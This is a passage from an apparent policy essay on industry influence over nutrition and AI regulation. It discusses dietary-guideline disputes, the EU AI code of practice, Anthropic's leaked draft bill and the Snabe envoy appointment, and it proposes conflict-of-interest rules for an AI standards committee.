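HHS has a reasonable case on disclosure. It listed each reviewer's ties over three years, while the departments had pooled the 2025 committee's answers and covered only one year. The National Institutes of Health assigned two outside peer reviewers to each review and chose them partly for having no conflicts of interest, and the authors had to answer every comment. HHS also argued that earlier editions relied too heavily on observational studies.

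The critics' strongest objections are about procedure. HHS picked the reviewers through a federal contract, so there was no public call for nominations and no public meetings. Mark Kennedy, a lawyer for the Physicians Committee (no relation to the health secretary), said that disclosing conflicts at the end "isn't really going to cut it", because nobody outside government could judge whether the group was balanced. The Physicians Committee has asked the government to withdraw the edition. CSPI adds that most of the reviews were narrative, with authors choosing what to discuss, rather than systematic.

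HHS also set an uneven standard of proof. It assumed that minimally processed foods are good and required "high-quality, causal evidence" before recommending anything that could favour highly processed foods over them. Butter and steak count as minimally processed, but vegetable oil does not, because HHS describes such foods as free of extracted oils. Advice to replace butter with oil therefore needs strong evidence, ideally from randomised trials, while advice to keep eating butter needs almost none. As in the dispute over the 2019 red-meat recommendations, the standard of proof determined much of the conclusion.

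In a letter to both secretaries, 210 researchers, doctors and dietitians objected to the procedure and the advice, according to CSPI's *Health and science professionals question scientific basis of 2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines*. Christopher Gardner, a member of the 2025 committee, said the committee had reviewed the full body of evidence before it linked more plant protein and less red meat with better health.

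Some conservatives think the earlier process was the captured one. A writer for the conservative Claremont Institute argues that the committees systematically shut out dissenters and drew the same researchers from the same institutions "decade after decade", and that members had ties to food and drug companies. The counts from earlier committees give the complaint about ties good support. The complaint about dissenters is plausible too, since a field that mostly agrees will tend to appoint people who agree. But neither point shows that the rejected advice was wrong. The "health equity" objection also doesn't explain the rejections very well, since the 2015 committee had also advised people to eat less red meat and every recent edition had limited saturated fat.

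Whether the 2026 edition counts as capture depends on why its advice changed. Nestle thinks the reviewers reached "precisely the conclusions decided in advance" by the two secretaries. If so, the reviewers' industry ties may do more to explain why the government chose them than what it decided. No document yet shows that the beef or dairy industry asked for the change. The edition's criticism of processed food is weak evidence against capture, though, because advice to avoid processed food leads some people to buy meat instead.

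### How the EU code changed between drafts

Readers can follow how the EU code of practice for general-purpose models changed because the Commission published its drafts. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities, civil society and governments registered for the first meeting in September 2024. Independent experts chaired four working groups and published drafts in November, December and March. The final version came out in July 2025, more than two months late.

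Everyone who registered could comment in writing. The Commission also gave the model providers their own workshops with the chairs, because the providers would have to follow the code. But the workshops let them argue against particular sentences in front of the people writing them.

The clearest change concerned discrimination. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, the severe and widespread ones that companies would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies might consider. The final code names four risks that every signatory with a model of this kind must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must still consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks, but they largely decide for themselves whether a risk to those rights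 is serious enough to assess.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, says the code was "diluted at each stage until protections for human rights were made optional". That is a fair criticism of how the code treats discrimination, but too sweeping for the code as a whole. The final text still tells companies to bring in outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, although large developers had attacked the idea. Meta refused to sign the code. The change on discrimination may also have an innocent explanation, because some chairs and commenters wanted the code to concentrate on catastrophic risks and leave discrimination to other laws.

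### Counting 249 instances

Birhane and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt so far to catalogue the AI industry's influence on regulation. Seven of them met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports. They combined these discussions with earlier research to list 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five groups. The mechanisms include lobbying, bribery, hiring former officials, hyping a technology and "playing victim".

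They then applied the list to 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a pool that experts had collected and sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. The Reuters search returned 24,629 results, which they narrowed to 181 by source, keyword and relevance before sampling. Two people labelled each article separately and then settled their differences. They found 249 instances of items on the list, 79 in the experts' articles and 170 in the Reuters ones. Breaking existing laws, or interpreting them in a self-serving way, was among the most common.

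The figure of 249 counts mentions of tactics in news stories, not regulations that an industry captured. A company breaking copyright law counts, for example, even though that changes no rule. The paper states that it did not try to measure how much capture happens or whether any tactic affected a regulation.

The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the experts' articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones, and the movement of staff between government and industry appeared in 24 per cent of the experts' articles and 5 per cent of the Reuters ones. The experts had collected articles about capture, so they found more of it. The labels were uncertain too, as the two readers agreed completely on only 21 of the 100 articles before discussion and had no label in common on 35.

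The study is more useful as a checklist and a record of the arguments companies and their supporters make. The readers found such arguments in 49 articles and sorted them into 11 types. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape.

### Who informs regulators

Companies can also influence a rule by supplying the information behind it. In the United States, agencies usually publish a proposed rule or a list of questions and invite public comments. Scholars use the term "information capture" for cases where a company that knows more than everyone else floods the agency with technical material that nobody else can check.

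Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then removed duplicates from mass campaigns and very short submissions, most of which came from individuals. This left 2,664 comments. They used an AI model to extract every source cited and then compared commenters, adjusting for comment length.

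Businesses submitted the most comments, 709, but cited less than any other kind of organisation. Comments of equal length from universities, governments, civil society and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

Businesses did not cite their own work more than others did, although the authors had also expected this because food companies had done so in an earlier study of public health consultations. About half of all the organisations and individuals cited themselves at least once, but 38 of 779 accounted for 55 per cent of self-citations. Those 38 comprised 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

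This is good evidence that companies are not winning the formal comment process by overwhelming regulators with references, but weaker evidence about information capture in general. A developer's most valuable information is what it knows about its own unreleased models, which it can share in a meeting or in a comment without citations. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used their sources or whether regulators took any notice. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An official can cite a comment mainly to show a court that the agency read it.

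### The bill that Anthropic circulated

A company that writes the first draft of a law has more influence than one that comments on somebody else's. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been sending to congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, summarises its main terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
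- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.
- Outside evaluators would check developers' models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.
- The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights.

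Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) identifies big differences, including that evaluators under Anthropic's draft could certify themselves, with no standards or licence. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The pollution audits in Gujarat give that prediction some support. By contrast, a House draft from June would have had a federal official license the evaluators, who would audit large developers twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

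The other difference was how hard it would be to block a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that nothing required the court to weigh the harm of *not* blocking the model. Hashim concludes that the bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. He also thinks it improved on FRONTIER in some respects, including company security and what happens when a model escapes containment.

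Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied publicly, and Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that lawmakers had asked what Anthropic's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the text did not contain everything the company wanted. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that the power to halt a model needed some protection against abuse. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Anthropic offered further discussion of thresholds and blocking but no specific change.

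The worry about abuse is serious, because a president could use a broad blocking power to punish a company. Mowshowitz accepts this but argues that some AI disasters could not be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He adds that the evaluator the developer picked might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

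Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the team had gone beyond its intended task and that he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). That makes a deliberate plan by him less likely, but if a congressional office had copied the text, the law would have been the same whether or not he had planned it.

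Like the Sugar Research Foundation's report to the dental institute, Anthropic's draft gave officials wording they could reuse. But the foundation's role stayed hidden for more than 40 years, whereas Anthropic's draft became public while Congress was still deciding. By early December, a revised FRONTIER Act would no longer override stronger state laws, according to a survey of the bills by Transformer, the publication Hashim writes for. Anthropic's wording had not become the basis for the main bills.

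### When strict rules help big companies

So far the worry has been that an industry obtains weak rules. The opposite worry, which goes back to Stigler, is that large firms want strict ones.

Suppose that complying with an AI safety law costs any developer $20 million a year. That is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, and 20 per cent for one with $100 million. The large company might gladly pay this to get rid of a smaller competitor. It would gain even more if the law copied its existing practices, because it would then pay almost nothing extra.

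In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that AI companies will lobby for rules that keep out competitors, because technology firms have been "remarkably unlikely" to do so in recent decades. He worries more that other interest groups, such as lawyers, doctors and media companies, would use a central AI regulator to slow down a technology that threatens their incomes. Ball wants competing private bodies to certify developers, who would get some protection from lawsuits in return, so he has a reason to stress the dangers of a single government regulator. The arguments that Birhane and colleagues collected support him to some extent, since all 11 types were against regulation or for lighter, later or more uniform rules. But a company that wanted strict rules to shut out its rivals would be unlikely to tell a reporter.

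An observer therefore has to look at what a company asks for in the text.

| What to check | A company that wants weak rules | A company that wants to shut out rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for small developers | Has little reason to care | Opposes them |
| Cost of complying | Wants it low for everyone | Accepts a high cost that is the same for everyone |
| Duties that only the largest developers must meet | Opposes them | Opposes them |
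| Stricter state laws | Wants to override them | Has less reason to override them if they burden rivals more |
| Loudest critics of its proposals | Safety and consumer groups | Small developers |

The row on duties for the largest developers is the best test of sincerity. A company that supports costly duties for itself but not for its small rivals is probably not after either kind of advantage. California's 2025 law on advanced AI comes close to this case, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's support for that law counts against the idea that it wanted to shut out small rivals, though the company gave up little by supporting it because it was already doing much of what the law required.

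Anthropic's 2026 draft mostly fits the pattern of weak rules. Self-certified evaluators would be cheap for everyone, the draft would override some state laws, and its loudest critics were safety advocates. But it would also make outside evaluation compulsory, which a company that wanted no rules would not have proposed.

The promised rewrite will give observers more evidence about Anthropic's motives. A version that let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators would be hard to explain as self-interest, because it would take some control away from Anthropic and give it no obvious advantage over larger competitors. If Anthropic changes only the wording on state laws, the critics' interpretation will look stronger.

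## Conflict-of-interest rules that could work

Conflict-of-interest rules use three remedies, each stronger than the last. Disclosure requires people to declare a tie, recusal keeps them out of decisions it affects, and exclusion bars them from serving. Nutrition bodies have tried all three. Their rules often looked strict but changed little, usually because officials defined conflicts narrowly or published disclosures too late.

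### US ethics law and its waivers

Members of the dietary advisory committee are "special government employees", temporary advisers who come under a slightly relaxed version of federal ethics law. The central provision, a criminal statute, bars them from working on a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, an employer or a company with which they are discussing a job. An adviser with such an interest has to sell it, withdraw from the matter or get a waiver. The official who appoints the committee can grant a waiver by certifying in writing that the government's need for the adviser outweighs the potential conflict.

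The statute does little to limit conflicts of interest in dietary advice. It covers only particular matters, which must focus on specific parties or an identifiable group, such as one company's drug or a rule for one industry. Advice to the whole population probably doesn't qualify. A standing exemption also lets committee members take part in matters that affect their employer only as one of a class. These limits help explain how the ethics office cleared all 20 members of the 2020 committee, although Mialon and colleagues later found industry ties for 19 of them.

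The law has more force at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose committees vote on individual drugs. A 2006 study by Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of the agency's drug committees. At least one participant had declared a conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings, but only 1 per cent of members recused themselves. Removing every conflicted vote would not have changed the result of any meeting. That is fairly reassuring, though counting votes doesn't show how much conflicted members influenced their colleagues beforehand.

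Federal committees can also include "representatives", who speak for an industry or another group. The statute doesn't apply to them because everyone is assumed to know whose interests they defend. Company staff on a standards committee are in much the same position, but that assumption is wrong if outsiders can't find out who employs them.

### The 2017 advice and the 2023 list

In 2017 the National Academies recommended that candidates for the committee declare financial and non-financial interests on a public form, and that the committee's final report explain how the departments had managed any conflicts. CSPI's *Groups urge disclosure of potential financial conflicts* quotes another recommendation, to "make a list of provisional appointees open for public comment", with short biographies and known conflicts.

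The departments followed only some of this advice. According to Kraak, they appointed the 2020 committee before fully putting the advice into practice. In January 2023 they announced the next committee without first asking for comments on a provisional list. CSPI and 14 other groups then asked for disclosure of the members' conflicts of interest, and in late April the departments published the list that pooled all 20 members' answers.

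CSPI's *Federal agencies are obscuring potential conflicts of interest* points out that the list relied on voluntary answers and gave no dollar amounts. The list mixed the American Egg Board and Beyond Meat with universities, charities and government agencies. The departments said the law barred them from releasing the form on which members had declared their interests. CSPI replied that the departments could write a second form they could legally publish, as the FDA does for its own committees.

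Nestle (2023) noted in *Dietary Guidelines Advisory Committee* that the complaint had united CSPI with the Nutrition Coalition, although the two groups disagree about dietary fat. Both wanted members' ties disclosed by name. Nestle agreed, but questioned how much those ties mattered when the departments chose the questions and wrote the final text.

The pooled list was also unfair to members without industry ties, since readers could suspect any of the 20. HHS named its reviewers' ties in 2026, but only when it published the finished edition, too late to choose someone else.

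### Canada keeps industry out of the drafting

Health Canada adopted stricter conflict-of-interest rules for the food guide it published in January 2019. The advisory committee for the previous guide, from 2007, had included people from dairy, vegetable oil and packaged food organisations. The officials who drafted the 2019 guide did not meet food industry representatives and left industry-commissioned reports out of the evidence. Companies could still respond to public consultations.

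The new guide no longer gave milk products their own food group, and it told people to choose plant protein more often and to drink water. Officials had shut industry out of the drafting, and they published this advice despite dairy producers' objections to the change. This is only one case, however, and nutrition research had also advanced since 2007, so the same officials might have written the same guide even if they had met with industry.

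The rule also covered only one department. In 2017 the Globe and Mail reported on internal memos in which agriculture officials warned that advice to eat more plant protein would hurt meat and dairy producers. The ban on commissioned reports did not cover every industry-funded study, so sponsored trials could still influence the guide through independent reviews.

A ban on meetings with AI developers would deprive officials of far more information than Canada's ban on meetings with the food industry did, because officials cannot learn much about unreleased models without meeting the developers. A better rule for AI would let officials hold the meetings but require them to publish what each company asked for.

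### What happens when advisers disclose

Disclosure is the usual response to conflicts of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, call its ubiquity the one "striking constant" across very different policies. Disclosure takes little effort and doesn't disrupt anyone's business, but it can backfire.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. Some students saw a jar briefly from a distance, guessed how much money it held, and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students inspected the jar closely and sent the guessers a suggested figure. Some of these advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. Some of the guessers whose advisers earned more for high guesses knew about that incentive.

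Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers did not know about the incentive and $24 when they did. The guessers who knew about it marked the advice down further, but by less than $3, which didn't make up for the extra $4. Disclosure left the guessers worse off and the advisers better off.

Cain and colleagues give two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest may make advice more biased. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict may feel morally free to exaggerate, and one who expects others to discount the advice has a reason to inflate it first. Moore concluded, in Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, that policy on conflicts should look more at "eliminating them and not just disclosing them".

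The advisers in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* had fewer restraints than most committee members do. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) notes that they had no reputation to protect and that nothing besides disclosure restrained them. Committee members argue with other experts for years, and their colleagues can check what they say. In later experiments, disclosure worked better when the people receiving the advice could punish a biased adviser. When advisers could choose whether to accept the conflict of interest, disclosure led more of them to turn it down.

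These results suggest that the timing of declarations is important. If candidates declare their ties before appointment, rather than when the final report is published, they can still sell their shares or drop a client, and whoever appoints them can choose someone else.

### Rules for AI bodies today

JTC 21, the committee writing the EU's AI standards, has weaker rules than the dietary committee. CEN-CENELEC's *Code of Conduct for delegates, experts and observers* requires members to act in good faith and avoid "collusive, anticompetitive or dominant behaviour". It does not require them to declare interests or withdraw from decisions. If a member breaks the code, the chair issues a reminder and, after a second breach, informs the body that appointed the member.

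CEN and CENELEC ask for more from people working on the organisations' own strategy. Their *Strategy 2030 Project Code of Conduct* requires these people to declare actual and potential conflicts and set aside their company's position. CEN and CENELEC also tell participants that they may collect CVs and each person's "stakeholder category", so they already have a way to ask who represents whom. Denmark's national standards body goes further by letting anyone find out which companies and organisations take part in its committees. Its rules also allow it to name individuals who consent (Danish Standards, 2026).

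The EU has a much stricter rule for the scientific panel that advises the Commission on general-purpose AI. The AI Act requires the panel's members to be independent of every AI provider and to publicly declare their interests. The Commission advertised for 60 such experts in 2025.

Staff at the US and UK government AI institutes are subject to the ordinary rules for officials. US staff are covered by the criminal statute on financial interests, but most of those who file disclosure forms do so confidentially. British civil servants must declare relevant interests to their department, and senior ones need approval for outside jobs for up to two years after they leave. These rules were not written with AI in mind, and they do not cover the company experts an institute consults.

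Outside evaluators mostly set their own conflict-of-interest rules. METR refuses developers' money, but nothing obliges a competitor to do the same. Governments might also give evaluators a financial reason to be strict. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market of private AI regulators and recommends that governments pay them unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

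### The Special Envoy for Industrial AI

The EU's rules for individual advisers look strict too. The European Commission's *Special advisers* says each adviser must sign a declaration that their outside activities do not conflict with the role. A 2026 case shows how officials can apply such a rule.

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its first Special Envoy for Industrial AI, an unpaid post until 31 March 2027. Snabe has chaired the supervisory board of Siemens since 2018, and Eunews (2026) reported that the company was said to have lobbied against overly strict AI rules. *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* describes a wide brief that includes data centres, large language models and how innovation fits with EU law. The Commission said a thorough assessment had ensured there was no conflict of interest.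 Snabe would suspend his roles at Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai, but the Commission did not make him leave Siemens.

The Good Lobby's *The 1st EU's AI envoy has a conflict of interest* (2026) explains why four campaign groups want the Commission to revoke Snabe's appointment. It says he still holds more than $4 million of C3.ai stock and sits on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power to data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with stakes in Nvidia and Amazon. Siemens spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying in Brussels.

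Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament also raised concerns (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*). When journalists asked about the risks, a Commission spokesperson promised solid safeguards but gave no details (Agence Europe, 2026, *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place*).

On 10 September, the European Ombudsman took up the Commission's failure to answer the groups' June letter, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) reports that the groups had received no reply by then. The second case, described in the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), published on 12 November,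 concerns the appointment itself and whether the Commission followed its own rules, though an inquiry is not a finding against anyone.

The Commission reasonably argues that special advisers work part-time because they have careers elsewhere, and that its own staff lacked Snabe's depth of industrial experience. It is harder to see why Snabe should suspend a role at C3.ai but keep the one at Siemens, which has a direct interest in EU rules on industrial AI.

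A rule that lets advisers serve only after declaring that they have no conflict may be part of the problem, because it gives officials who want a particular adviser a reason to define "conflict" so narrowly that the adviser has none. Disclosures would be more honest if advisers could declare a conflict and still serve, as long as the form listed what they would stay out of.

### A rule set for an AI standards committee

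The rules below borrow from bodies that already use something similar.

| Rule | What it would require | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Named disclosure | Before appointment, each person publishes employers, clients, grants, shares and job offers from the past three years, with rough sums | HHS's 2026 list of its reviewers' ties, without the sums |
| Recusal | A person with a tie to an affected company can answer questions but cannot draft or vote on that clause | The World Health Organization's cancer agency |
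| Unconflicted chair and majority | The chair and more than half of the members have no ties to AI developers | The Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards for clinical guidelines |
| Public minutes | Minutes appear within a month and show which organisation proposed each change | US law on federal advisory committees |
| Paid seats | A public fund pays for members from consumer, labour and civil rights groups | EU grants to four such organisations |
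| Waiting periods | The chair and unconflicted members spend a year away from AI developers before and after their term | Limits on US and EU officials who change jobs |
| Written reasons | Anyone who overrules the committee's technical advice publishes an explanation | The US Clean Air Act |

**Named disclosure** would have revealed most of what the campaign groups found about Snabe. The form should include shares because someone who suspends a board seat still holds them. It should also include sums, which help readers tell a single speaking fee from a large contract. Kraak complained that the 2020 counts didn't make this distinction. The rule would be hardest on consultants, and those who cannot name a client could attend but not vote. Public lists can also bring personal attacks. Kraak describes how, after a 2015 *BMJ* article mapped the industry ties of British nutrition advisers, several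 of their colleagues wrote in to defend them. If a public body published every tie with its context, critics would have less need to compile their own lists.

**Recusal** works best if the group can still draw on the conflicted person's knowledge. The cancer agency allows experts with conflicts to attend its reviews as "invited specialists", who share what they know but cannot chair the meeting, write up the cancer evidence or take part in the final judgement. The agency followed these rules in 2015 when it classified processed meat as a cause of cancer. JTC 21's working groups decide by consensus, so recusal there would have to mean that the chair does not count a conflicted member's objection. The drawback is steady argument over which clauses affect which companies.

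The Institute of Medicine, now part of the National Academies, recommended that the chair of a panel writing clinical guidelines have no conflicts of interest and that members with conflicts be a minority. No experiment shows how much these limits improve a guideline. The case for a chair without conflicts on a standards committee is mostly practical, because the chair judges when the members have reached consensus. Recruiting suitable people takes time, and some good candidates will be ruled out as chair.

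Committees often resist public minutes because members might speak less freely. The US Federal Reserve provides some evidence of this. Its rate-setters learned in 1993 that transcripts of their meetings would become public, and economists found that newer members then brought more data to the discussion but also conformed more. Minutes that name organisations rather than individuals would avoid some of that pressure. The Commission also fears that public minutes would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, but what their members sell is the finished standards.

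The EU already partly funds public-interest members. The European Commission's grants average €1.37 million a year for the consumer body, €833,000 for the environmental one and €366,000 for the trade unions' confederation, covering all their standards work. Small Business Standards gets €1.65 million. More money hasn't always meant more work on AI. The trade unions' confederation gets the smallest grant but leads a task group, while the environmental body mainly monitors the discussions. The groups told the Commission's evaluators that long procedures and a lack of specialist skills held them back. Five half-time experts at a full cost of €80,000 each would cost €400,000 a year, a small sum compared with what developers spend on staff. But paid members may become reluctant to criticise whoever pays them, so a fund with fixed multi-year terms would be safer than annual grants.

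Waiting periods are easy to ignore. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that when the Ombudsman reviewed 15 EU agencies and 54 job moves, only four agencies checked whether former staff respected the limits on their new work. The review led to guidelines on good practice, according to Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026). AI changes quickly, so a specialist who had to wait a year could lose a good deal of up-to-date knowledge as well as pay. A narrower limit would reduce these losses. The Commission once let an official join a law firm on condition that the official avoided a list of past cases. It updated the list after the move, and the Ombudsman judged its approach robust. An AI committee could likewise let a former member join a developer but not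 work on that developer's compliance with the standard.

**Written reasons** are the least burdensome requirement. Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency must explain any important difference between its proposed air-quality standards and its scientific advisers' recommendations, and a court can review the explanation. In nutrition, the reasons that officials published in 2020 and 2026 did not change the outcome, but they let critics see and dispute the standard of proof that officials had used.

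All these rules would have to cover the national committees as well as JTC 21. Otherwise a company could send its people to those committees instead.

### An invented committee of 20

The committee in this example is invented, and so are its members. It is writing a standard for AI systems, and its 20 seats go to:

- seven employees of AI developers
- four consultants, two of whom have developers as clients
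- five academics, one with shares in a developer and one with a research grant from another
- two people from civil society groups
- two officials, one of whom has a job offer from a developer

Twelve of the 20 therefore have a tie to a developer (7 + 2 + 2 + 1), and eight do not.

The committee's first decision sets a limit on acceptable risk for every developer. Its second sets a test for hiring software, which only two of the developers sell. Four members have ties to those two companies, three as employees and one as a consultant.

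| Rule | Votes on the risk limit | Votes on the hiring test |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | 20, of whom 12 have ties | 20, of whom 4 have ties |
| Recusal, when members declare only their employer | 13, of whom 5 have ties | 17, of whom 1 has a tie |
| Recusal, when members declare everything | 8 | 16 |
| Exclusion, with the empty seats left unfilled | 8 | 8 |
| Exclusion, with the empty seats refilled | 20 | 20 |

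If the rules require only disclosure, the 12 members with industry ties can still pass a lenient risk limit by simple majority without persuading anyone else.

If members declare only their employers, the seven who work for developers are recused, but five people with less visible ties stay. Those five need only two more votes for a majority of the remaining 13, so the declaration form has to cover clients, shares and job offers as well.

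If all 12 members with industry ties recuse themselves, eight voters remain, and five of them could set the risk limit for the whole industry. That is a small group to decide a standard, and two absences would reduce the number needed to four. Requiring a majority of members to have no ties would help. The committee would replace three of the 12 with people who have none, so 11 members could vote on the limit and the nine remaining members with ties could still explain how the systems work.

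The committee loses very little by requiring recusal on the hiring test, because 16 people can still vote. But eight of them have ties to other developers, which might benefit from a harsh test of a rival's product. The committee would have to decide whether a competitor's employee has a conflict of interest, and it should treat the employee as conflicted if the competitor plans to enter the market.

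### Would strict rules empty the room?

The Commission's expert-group rules are less strict than it implies in its main objection to using them for JTC 21, which is that they would shut out AI providers. People whom the Commission appoints in a personal capacity must declare that they have no conflict of interest, but companies and trade associations can also sit on its expert groups as open representatives of their own interests. JTC 21 could make the same distinction.

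Exclusion would be a much more serious problem because it would remove every developer employee from the hypothetical committee, including most of the people who know whether a test would work on a real system. The committee could fill the seats again, but the new members might know less.

Recusing industry experts from votes keeps most of their knowledge available to the committee, but it may drive some of them away. A company pays its staff to attend standards meetings partly because they can influence the text, so it may send fewer if they can't vote. The loss is probably modest, since a company would still want to know what was coming and to warn the committee about mistakes. It would be sensible to try recusal on one standard first and record how many experts leave.

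The shortage of independent specialists is a reason to phase the rules in. A committee could start by requiring disclosure and a chair without conflicts of interest, then require a majority without conflicts two years later. The delay would give universities and public bodies time to train more specialists.

### Interests that are not about money

Critics of conflict rules point out that financial disclosure forms miss much of what biases people. Kraak cites four types of conflict that the US Office of Research Integrity recognises, including a "conflict of conscience", which arises from a person's moral beliefs. Researchers can also show "white hat" bias, producing misleading information for a cause they regard as righteous. An AI researcher who has spent ten years either warning about extinction or calling the idea absurd has something at stake when a committee discusses it.

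Some of these interests are partly financial and belong on the form. Many AI safety groups depend on a few philanthropic funders, and their staff may hesitate to contradict those funders. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic. Members whose group gets more than, say, a fifth of its budget from one donor should name that donor.

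Beliefs should be treated differently from financial interests. It is reasonable to ask members to list their published positions, and to balance the committee if they all agree. Excluding people for their opinions would be dangerous, because whoever appoints the committee would decide which opinions count as bias. HHS has already cited ideological bias as a reason for setting aside the dietary committee's report. If ideology were a disqualifying conflict, any new government could replace the experts it disliked and say it was enforcing the ethics rules.

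Career hopes are the hardest conflict of interest to deal with. An academic with no developer grant may still want to work for a developer one day, or have students who do. Disclosure forms can cover job offers, but questions about ambitions wouldn't be useful. The waiting period after a committee term delays a member's own move to a developer, but doesn't address the conflict created by their students' job prospects.
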